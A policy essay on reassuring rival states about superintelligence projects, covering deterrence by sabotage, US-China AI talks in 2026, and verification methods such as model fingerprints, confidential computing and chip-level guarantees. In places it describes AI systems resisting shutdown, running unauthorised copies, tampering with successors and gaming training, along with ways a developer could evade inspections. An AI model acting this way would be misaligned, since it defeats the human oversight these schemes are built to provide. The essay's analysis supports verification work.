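# What could reassure a rival that fears AI dominance, and what could reassure one that fears loss of control

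## Two fears about a rival's AI, and what an assurance has to do

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several American companies say they are trying to. If one country gets there well ahead of the rest, the others have reason to worry, and a rival that is worried enough might hack, sabotage or bomb the project before it finishes. So the country whose project is ahead (the leading state) has a security problem because of its lead. One way to reduce the problem is to convince the rival that it won't be harmed, and what would convince the rival depends on what it fears.

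A rival may fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. This could happen without malice. Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding behaviour they like, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. A system that behaved well in training might pursue something else once deployed, and almost any goal would give it a reason to prevent people from switching it off. If such an accident happened in California, the harm would spread beyond it.

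The rival may instead fear that the developers will keep control and the system will do exactly what its owner wants. The owner could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. In the usual scenario, this advantage comes from military research. A state with a vast number of AI systems working as engineers might find a way to track every enemy submarine, or build a missile shield that works, and its rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer protect them.

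### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known argument that a rival would act on these fears. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if the United States started an all-out project to build superintelligence, China would have grounds to disable it without knowing whether the Americans would keep control of the system. If they lost control, the system would threaten everyone's survival, including China's, and if they kept control and the system was powerful, the United States would threaten China's survival. Washington can foresee China's response and should hesitate to start. The paper calls the resulting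 standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them.

The sabotage escalates in steps. Spies read the developers' messages. Insiders or hackers then covertly spoil a training run, so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody is sure why. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the available defences weak, since an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and insiders could still sabotage it. They hold that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers. They also want to make that situation safer, with an agreed ladder of escalation,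 data centres far from cities, and inspections that let a rival distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre running AI for customers.

The two-way split leaves out the case in which the project stays under control but produces nothing decisive. The paper's chart of outcomes includes this case, and it also ends in escalation, because Beijing treats the attempt itself as hostile.

Critics mostly accept the fears but doubt the threat of sabotage. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that AI research is automated gradually, so a project never crosses a clear line, and a foreign government would struggle to detect the crossing if it did. Inspections would help, but a rival would have to obtain them by threatening sabotage over a line that it needs the inspections to monitor. Sabotage may also only delay a project.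 Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably hit about 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, also objected that a state loses about as much by halting its project under threat as by having a rival wreck it, so it has little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote this objection in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to go on, because it pushes that state toward slower and less risky methods. They also argue that vague red lines can deter, and that the dangerous phase would probably last months or years, which is long enough to notice.

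In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates the odds of such a confrontation. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power at about 70%, the chance that China would then attack hard enough to delay the project by six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would back down at 60%. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25% chance of all three. These are one analyst's guesses, but 25% is not small for a series of events that could include attacks on American soil.

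Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss promises as an alternative. They write that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, and that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful use. Patell and Guest (2026) object in *Demonstrating Restraint* that this overlooks the possibility that a state could deliberately earn its rivals' trust.

### One threat, two remedies

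The two fears fit into one argument partly because they share a cause. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the dangerous moment to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. In their illustration, developers make 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of advances would fit into a year. Such rapid progress could put one country far ahead of the others, and human oversight would be weakest while it lasted, so destroying the data centre in time would prevent both dangers.

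An assurance that answers one of these fears can leave the other untouched. If the leading state proves to everyone's satisfaction that its system will obey it, a rival that feared an escaped AI can relax, but a rival that feared domination has learned only that the leading state has a weapon it can rely on. If the leading state somehow binds itself never to threaten another country's independence, that answers the fear of domination but gives no protection if the system escapes the state's control, because the commitment doesn't constrain the system.

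A game-theoretic paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), helps to explain why the rival finds it so hard to sit still. It starts from a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits survives. A first strike there pays only if the prize is worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, D is the damage from a nuclear war, and I is the up-front cost. Ignore the up-front cost and put the chance of success at one in ten, and the prize has to be worth nine times the damage. So both sides wait. The follower in an AI race gets no such shelter from waiting. In the model its payoff drops to about zero if the leader's AI is aligned (that is, if it pursues the goals its developers intended), and it bears the full cost of ruin if the AI is not. An assurance has to improve that payoff, so that waiting becomes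 bearable again.

### Whether anyone could dominate

In the model, a leader who succeeds always dominates completely. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks this is unlikely. His essay "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" appears in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

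Fearon points out that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army. North Korea has 7% of the American population and a tiny economy, but its warheads make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that protection, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, airborne bombers and buried stores all at once, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The defender could meanwhile scatter decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. If a missile shield worked, a desperate state could smuggle warheads into enemy territory in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon allows one exception, an AI that could brainwash a country's commanders or leaders, but adds that nuclear weapons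 might not then be among the five biggest problems.

This is a strong argument that outright conquest is unlikely, but it is less reassuring about what Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance", such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure without touching its missiles. Fearon answers that a nuclear state can resist coercion on vital matters by raising the risk of nuclear war. That may be true, but a government that has to do so whenever its power grid fails is still in a bad position. Rendall and colleagues add that a danger can be hard to picture without being improbable. Humans guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans could beat them.

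Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI as a threat in its own right. So even if he is right about nuclear deterrence, he has answered the fear of domination but not the fear of lost control.

Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, argues that stability depends less on how close anyone is to advanced AI than on what leaders believe about it. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is months away from a disarming strike has the same motive for preventive war (war started now to stop another state from becoming stronger later) as a leader who rightly thinks so. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered preventive action to cripple China's nuclear programme, but held back. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what its AI will do, but concedes that Washington has little influence here compared with companies that talk up the technology to attract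 investors.

Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but carelessness about control more likely. Patell and Guest think reassurance is feasible only because rivals have doubts. A rival may be unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy the rival's independence. An assurance then only has to reduce the rival's fear below the level at which an attack looks worthwhile.

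### The United States and China in late 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

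It is less clear that China is racing for superintelligence than American politicians tend to assume. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it is racing, at least in public, but warn that it might start if it becomes convinced that the Americans are. Worry about losing control also seems to be growing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe and controllable. It argues that the worse states expect a loss of control to be, the more likely a joint moratorium is to serve each state's own interests.

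It is unclear who would give an assurance on the American side, because private companies build the systems and make many of the important decisions. Mueller describes China's AI effort as more centrally controlled, and suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use what an American lab had built. Patell and Guest think the gap between company and state matters less than it seems. The Pentagon already buys from the leading labs, under awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. And when DeepMind, a Google company, built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers read it as a sign of American state power. A Chinese official may therefore hold Washington responsible for whatever the companies do. But a president's promise restrains a company only if a law or contract gives it that force, and a company's promise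 does not restrain the Pentagon.

### What makes something an assurance

An assurance is a statement or act meant to convince another state that it will not be harmed, either unconditionally or as long as it meets a condition. A threat makes harm conditional on something the rival might do. The two often go together, because a threat gives a rival no reason to comply if it expects the same harm whatever it does.

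A concession may or may not reassure a rival. When the United States allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, it gave up something of value without telling Beijing what it would do with a superintelligence. A statement of good will describes how leaders feel now but doesn't commit anyone to future action. Mueller groups reassurance with rewards, apart from defence and retaliation, because it makes not attacking more attractive to the rival, while defence and retaliation make attacking less attractive. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance serves the United States' own interests, because a preventive war would badly harm the country even if it won. They also note that at points in the Cold War, Washington shaped its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its capacity to win.

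To work, an assurance must address the fear the rival actually holds, and the rival must be able to check that the leading state is doing what it said. The leading state must also still have a reason to keep its word once it has grown stronger. This is the hardest requirement to meet, because greater power removes the penalties for breaking it. Patell and Guest note that an assurance need not last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does.

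The incident channel agreed in September meets some of these requirements. It is relevant to the fear of loss of control, because Beijing would want to hear quickly if an American system began doing things its developers could not stop. Each side can check that the other answers, but not that it reports everything it should. No one knows how long the channel will last. It does not address the fear of dominance, because an American system that worked perfectly would produce no incident to report.

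## Telling which fear a rival holds

The leading state needs to know which fear its rival holds before it offers an assurance, because an assurance can address one fear but not the other. Asking the rival is not enough, because it has reasons not to answer candidly. The leading state can work out how a rival with each fear would behave, then look for behaviour that only one fear explains.

### An obedient system and a shared one

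Suppose the leading state builds a superintelligence and proves, to everyone's satisfaction, that the system will always obey its government and can't escape, misread an order or develop goals of its own. That rules out loss of control, so a rival that still objects fears dominance.

Suppose instead that the two states build a superintelligence together, own it equally, and can use it only with each other's consent. But nobody knows how to make it safe, and there is a real chance that it will escape their control. Neither state can use it to dominate the other, so a rival that objects to this project fears loss of control.

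A rival that rejects both projects holds both fears. One that accepts both probably doubts that superintelligence is coming or that it would change much. An ally of the leading state might also accept the obedient system, because the fear of dominance depends on who owns the system. The fear of losing control doesn't depend on the owner, so a state that holds it should object to its own unsafe system as much as to anyone else's.

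Both stories work only because they rule out certain complications. If one partner could copy the shared system and leave the project with it, a state that feared only dominance would reject the project too. And an obedient system could still cause a catastrophe if a careless government gave it a stupid order. Real offers come with these complications, so no one could infer much about a rival's motives from its refusal of an actual joint project.

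Varying how dangerous the shared system is helps show which fear a rival holds. A rival that would join at a 1% chance of escape but not at 20% has shown roughly how much danger it would accept in exchange for equality. Some officials might accept a lot. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Such an official may sincerely hold both fears, but he acts only on the fear of dominance.

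### Rivals that are harder to sort

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue in effect that any government which believes superintelligence would be decisive should fear both a rival's dominance and loss of control. A system able to overpower a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. The system would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control.

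I think this is right about how bad the two outcomes are, but a government also cares how likely they are, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the odds of losing control.

A government that believes American engineers will solve the control problem would fear only dominance. A government that agrees with Fearon that its nuclear weapons will keep deterring Washington could still fear an escaped AI system, because the system has no cities for those weapons to threaten.

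If a rival has both fears, it matters whether either one alone would be enough to make it attack. Delaney points out that a takeover by a misaligned American system would be no better for China than American domination. If Beijing agrees and thinks both are likely, removing one danger would still leave it with enough reason to attack.

Governments also disagree internally. Delaney treats China as a single decision-maker but calls this only "somewhat accurate". China's generals might reject the obedient system while its scientists reject the shared one. The fears that matter most are those of the people who would recommend sabotage, who probably work in military and intelligence services, where their job is to worry about foreign power. If so, safety talks among scientists could reassure the scientists without reassuring those officials.

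The American government is also visibly split. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. A Chinese analyst trying to establish what America fears would reach different conclusions depending on which man's statements they relied on.

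A rival's fear can also change while its beliefs stay the same. Delaney argues that the gap in capabilities matters, rather than any single threshold, and that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. A government could therefore worry little about dominance when it is two months behind but be very afraid of it when it is two years behind. But an escaped system threatens even a close follower, and a close race gives both sides more reason to skimp on safety. So as the gap widens, dominance may replace loss of control as the main worry.

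### Why stated motives are weak evidence

A state that is behind gains from a pause whether or not it cares about safety, because it can use the time to catch up. It also does better to ask for the pause on safety grounds, because foreign governments and part of the leading state's own public will support a pause to avoid a system that might kill everyone, but not one to keep the leading state from being stronger than its rival.

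The leading state, in turn, may be tempted to cite safety as a reason to keep chips, models and know-how from everyone else. Rendall and colleagues discuss a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, use some of it to make AI safe, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. His concern for safety may well have been sincere, but Beijing would find it hard to distinguish his plan from a plan for American dominance that includes a safety programme.

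A government can also cite safety to save face. Delaney suggests that if Chinese threats forced the United States to slow down, it might say it was acting on its own safety concerns. People can also pretend to fear dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that actors linked to the United States created and spread nearly all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. Some of them probably believe it, but others may be exaggerating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that want lighter regulation.

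A rival's statements are weak evidence of its sincerity, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leading state thinks a rival's safety worries are equally likely to be sincere or pretended. A sincere rival would call for caution 95% of the time, and a pretending one 90% of the time, since the call requires no sacrifice and might work. Hearing the call should therefore raise the leading state's estimate of sincerity only from 50% to about 51%. If the rival then shuts down one of its own training projects over a safety problem, which 30% of sincere rivals but only 3% of pretenders would do, the estimate should rise to about 91%.

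### Behaviour that would separate the sincere from the insincere

The obvious test is whether a state accepts the limits it demands of others. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack American data centres would also be willing to limit its own AI development in exchange for an American slowdown. A refusal would suggest that China wanted to overtake the United States rather than stop a dangerous technology.

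A rival's acceptance of equal limits is harder to interpret. A lagging state that fears only dominance should also welcome them, since they stop the leader from pulling further ahead. Separating the two fears requires evidence of restraint that puts the state further behind. If it delays its own strongest model over a safety problem, with no treaty and no matching delay abroad, the fear of dominance can't explain that choice.

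An offer of safety help works as a test in a similar way. The leading state could offer methods for monitoring and controlling AI systems, but no chips or stronger models. A rival that fears accidents should want this help even though it would still be behind. A rival that loses interest when it learns that no chips are included is more worried about being behind. But a rival that fears accidents might still refuse because it suspects that the software contains a back door. A rival more worried about being behind might accept, because techniques that make a model follow instructions better usually make it more useful.

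The leading state can face a similar test. If it restricts chip exports because it fears that someone will lose control of a powerful system, it should be willing to restrain its own companies, which have far more chips. If it restricts only foreigners, rivals will reasonably conclude that it is protecting its lead.

### What Beijing has said and done

Both fears appear in Chinese official texts. In July 2025 China's government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Li expressed a worry about being shut out, warning that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The 2024 version had already raised the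 possibility of a future system acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control.

The framework is slightly better evidence than a summit speech, because its main readers are Chinese developers and it earns little diplomatic credit, but it is not binding. China does have binding rules for its AI companies, including security assessments for public chatbots, but these mostly cover what the chatbots may say.

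In 2026 Chinese leaders adopted the phrase "under human control" for AI. According to China's account of the September summit in Washington, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent misuse of AI and that the technology must stay "always under human control" (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Foreign minister Wang Yi repeated the point in October (People's Daily, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Wang also wanted the two countries to discuss globally applicable rules, so that AI would promote "common prosperity" and "common security".

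An American superintelligence that obeyed the American president would literally be under human control, so it would satisfy the first half of Wang's formula, but it could wreck the second. The second half, about common prosperity and security, reflects the fear of dominance, although it is vague enough to cover ordinary trade complaints too. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary by the state outlet China Economic Net that 千龙网 (Qianlong) republished, is not a statement of policy, but it combines the same themes. It insists that humans must control AI and also criticises countries that guard against each other and put up technology and trade barriers.

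China seems to be acting more like a competitor than like a country frightened by AI. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can't recall them. A government that mainly feared loss of control would grow uneasy about this as models got stronger. But Beijing may think today's open models are too weak to be dangerous, so a better test will be whether it still allows open release once its companies have dangerous ones.

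### What Washington has said and done

American officials mostly talk about winning. In the foreword to *Winning the Race*, the AI action plan of July 2025, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's more recent slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and find that the administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. That is a little harsh on the action plan, which recommended research on controlling and interpreting AI systems.

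Other American voices carry less authority, but a rival may give them too much weight. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman observed at the time that this view had not yet had much influence on policy, and that Washington mainly wanted a general technological lead. They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991". Chinese and Russian readers are unlikely to find that comparison reassuring, because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

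Rendall and colleagues treat the repeated loosening of American export controls on chips as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. But in September the licensed chips still weren't moving, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). By the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Washington had imposed new curbs, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists among the threats to the countries' improved relations. The loosening is therefore weaker evidence than it was when Rendall and colleagues wrote.

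At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to work together on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). To Beijing, the United States looks like it is protecting its lead when it tightens limits on China's chips while rejecting international limits on American AI.

### The talks between them

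Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. Their officials held a first AI dialogue in September, alongside trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive, which is common diplomatic wording. A few days after the talks, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

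The American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is no evidence that Washington has agreed to negotiate about machines far more capable than people. On September 29 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and "Super Intelligence" is his preferred substitute. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "SI" where China's State Council writes "AI".

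The governments have left the important parts of the incident channel undecided. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would count. In mid-November EconoTimes found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government seriously frightened of an escaped AI system would presumably want those answers quickly.

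BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders went further in Shenzhen and agreed to set up minimum guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Because this account comes from an aggregator and does not fit well with Trump's speech, it is safer to treat the guardrails as a possibility than as a commitment.

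### Russia and Europe

Russian leaders talk about dependence on foreign AI. In November 2025 Vladimir Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that Russia could not accept critical reliance on foreign systems, and he called the issue a matter of sovereignty. This concern is closer to the fear of dominance than to the fear of loss of control, though Putin was talking about language models, not a disarming strike.

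Katzke and Futerman argue that Russia and China would both rationally see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence if it could plausibly break nuclear deterrence. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage such a project, because it can't hope to compete in AI by other means. These are inferences from Russia's position, not statements of Russian policy. If Delaney is right, Russia can't ease its fear of dominance by catching up, as a close follower could.

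European institutions have written the fear of loss of control into their rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess the risk of loss of control, along with risks from weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Because these rules bind companies in Europe's own market, they are better evidence of sincerity than an appeal to foreigners. The EU also wants its own large AI data centres and less dependence on American technology. This reflects a milder form of the fear of dominance, and nobody expects the EU to use force against the United States over it.

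### Whether China expects a sudden defeat

Chinese official texts don't show how urgent either fear is. The best-known judgement on this comes from Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project that proposes restraint and resilience in place of threats. Mazarr writes that Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. They also expect open-source models to win China lasting influence abroad, even if those models are less powerful.

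Mazarr attributes this to "most reports" on Chinese official thinking and doesn't name them, so readers can't easily check how close those experts are to Xi. Other work suggests the same. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Delaney finds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

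If this is right, Beijing has not yet had to decide how it would feel about the obedient system or the shared one, because it doesn't expect to face either soon. Its calls for human control may be sincere, but they are weak evidence of what it would do in a crisis. Mazarr accepts that the calm could end if a single, profound threshold forced one side to confront the possibility of strategic defeat. He thinks this is unlikely because he expects progress to be gradual and uneven. Delaney worries more that the doubters could be wrong about language models. In that case, China could keep working on other approaches, be surprised by an American breakthrough, and have very little time to work out which danger it feared more.

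## Verified safety practices and shared oversight

A rival that fears only loss of control can accept being behind, as long as the leading state's engineers keep control of the AI they build. Nobody can give it the proof of safety it would ideally want, because nobody knows how to establish that a very capable AI system will keep behaving well. The leading state can instead offer evidence of which tests it ran, how closely people watched the system, and what they did when something went wrong.

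The leading state has its own reasons to be careful, since an AI system that escaped control would harm it too. But developers in a close race are tempted to skimp on testing, and a rival can't tell a careful project from a hasty one unless the leading state lets it check.

### What the leading state could offer

The most obvious way to reassure a rival that fears loss of control is to offer agreed tests that a model must pass before release, but control could be lost before then. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for covert misbehaviour, warns in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with its successor, long before release. So the developer would also have to test before starting a large training run, using the previous model as a guide, and at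 fixed points during the run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest spacing the tests by how much computing the run has used.

The leading state could also promise to devote a minimum share of its computing power to supervising AI systems. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, expect developers to want adequate supervision in principle but to be tempted to interrupt their systems less and spend less on checking them. A rule could set the share and let developers choose the method. If the share were 5% (an invented figure), a developer running 100,000 chips would have to use 5,000 of them to check the work of the rest. An inspector could count those chips but would find it harder to tell whether they were doing useful work.

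Limits on AI that designs its successors would address the intelligence recursion directly. A rule might forbid any AI system to change the next model's training code or data until a named engineer has read and approved the change. This would be hard to enforce because companies already use AI agents internally, and an engineer who approves 500 changes a day can't read them all properly. Outside review of the danger has a precedent. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of that argument.

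The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September could carry alerts, but an alert without evidence may not be believed. As Aarne and Petrie point out, a state that reports a model gaming its own training may seem to be trying to frighten others into excessive caution. If its data centre keeps verifiable records of what it runs, the state can attach them to the alert as evidence.

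A shared right to halt a dangerous training run would reassure a rival most, because inspectors without one can only object to what they find. Baker and colleagues include halts among the rules that states could check for compliance. A developer that secretly kept training after a halt would end up with a stronger model whose training history it could not properly explain.

Chips could also enforce the halt. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that stop working unless a trusted party regularly renews their licence. If renewal needed both governments' signatures, either could stop a run by declining to sign. Alternatively, the chips could automatically follow a fixed rule, such as stopping after a failed test. A fixed rule would catch only the dangers its designers foresaw. But under any scheme of shared control, a rival that could halt runs at will could do so just to catch up. One compromise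 would give the rival a few emergency halts a year, each expiring after two weeks unless a joint technical panel extended it. Two weeks might be enough time to examine the evidence without changing who is ahead.

### Checking one claim, step by step

Suppose a developer claims that a model passed the agreed tests and is the one now running. The developer won't hand over the model's weights, because anyone who has them has the system. The inspectors won't hand over their test questions either, and *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass them while defeating their purpose.

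The procedure therefore has to work while both sides keep secrets. Combining the methods of Baker and colleagues with those of Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, it would go roughly like this:

1. Both sides inspect the test program line by line. The program loads a model, asks it questions and scores the answers, but the questions themselves are in a separate file.
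2. The developer calculates a fingerprint of the model, known as a cryptographic commitment, and gives it to the inspectors. This is a short string of characters derived from the weights. Any change to the weights would produce a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights.
3. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the inspectors load the encrypted questions, into a computer that both sides trust. It might sit in a neutral data centre that they built and guard together. Or it might use confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that unlocks encrypted data only for a program that both parties have approved.
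4. The program confirms that the model matches the fingerprint, runs the tests and produces a signed result, which can be as short as "pass" or "fail". The developer checks that nothing longer leaves the machine, so the weights can't leak out with the result.
5. The chips that run the model day to day produce signed certificates, which record that a model with this fingerprint gave this answer to this request. Trusted chips re-run a random sample of the requests to see whether the answers match.

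Without the last step, a developer could test a safe model and then run a different one. But the same model can give slightly different answers to the same request, so the comparison needs some tolerance, which a developer could try to exploit to swap in another model. Every update changes the fingerprint, so the developer must either repeat the tests or agree in advance which updates are too small to matter.

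| | What the developer sees | What the inspectors see |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Everything | The fingerprint |
| Test program | Everything | Everything |
| Test questions | Nothing | Everything |
| Test result | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |
| Requests from users | Everything | Whether a random sample matches |

The inspectors also need to know that the certificates account for nearly all the work the chips do. Otherwise the developer could run a second model and produce no certificates for it. Power meters and taps on network cables could expose large amounts of unexplained work, though not small amounts. These checks would not detect a secret data centre, so safety inspections depend on someone counting the chips. Baker and colleagues note that a verification scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will look for it.

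The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated that several organisations can inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data that none of them reveals. Harack thinks regulators could use the method at scale today for commercial models, but he says it might be foolhardy to rely on current confidential computing if the United States or China tried hard to break it. A case recounted by Baker and colleagues supports his caution. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

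### What chips can show and what people can see

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to give each AI chip a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor would record what the chip does and sign statements about it. Since neither government would trust a processor made by the other, Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting one from each side and locking the device if the two processors' outputs disagree.

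Inspectors would also examine a random sample of devices in detail. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored devices but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Sampling at this rate is tolerable for detecting a secret training run, which needs many chips, but it is poor protection against someone smuggling out a finished model, which might take only one doctored device. If flexHEGs were scarce, a developer could reserve them for testing finished models, which Aarne and Petrie think would still provide much of the confidence.

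Hardware can show which model ran and how it scored, but it can't show whether anyone ignored a warning. People on site can ask who reads the alerts from the monitoring system, whether the system covers every internal use of the model, and whether the engineer who approved a change understood it. People also make fraud harder, because it needs accomplices. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might talk. That protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people know what is going on.

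The inspectors could come from the rival or from a neutral body. A neutral body could more easily convince the developer that it isn't there to steal secrets, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a great power's intelligence services. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to do the interviews.

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They answered only "maybe" on whether a joint system could detect and respond to AI emergencies by then. They consider inspectors and interviews too unreliable to support an agreement alone, but governments can arrange these measures comparatively quickly. A rival that expects superintelligence within two or three years would have to depend heavily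 on them.

### The inspectors already inside AI companies

Outside evaluators began working with AI companies' internal systems in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR looked for signs that AI agents working inside the companies might act against them. It also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

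In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders study the material and report their conclusions. The company can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

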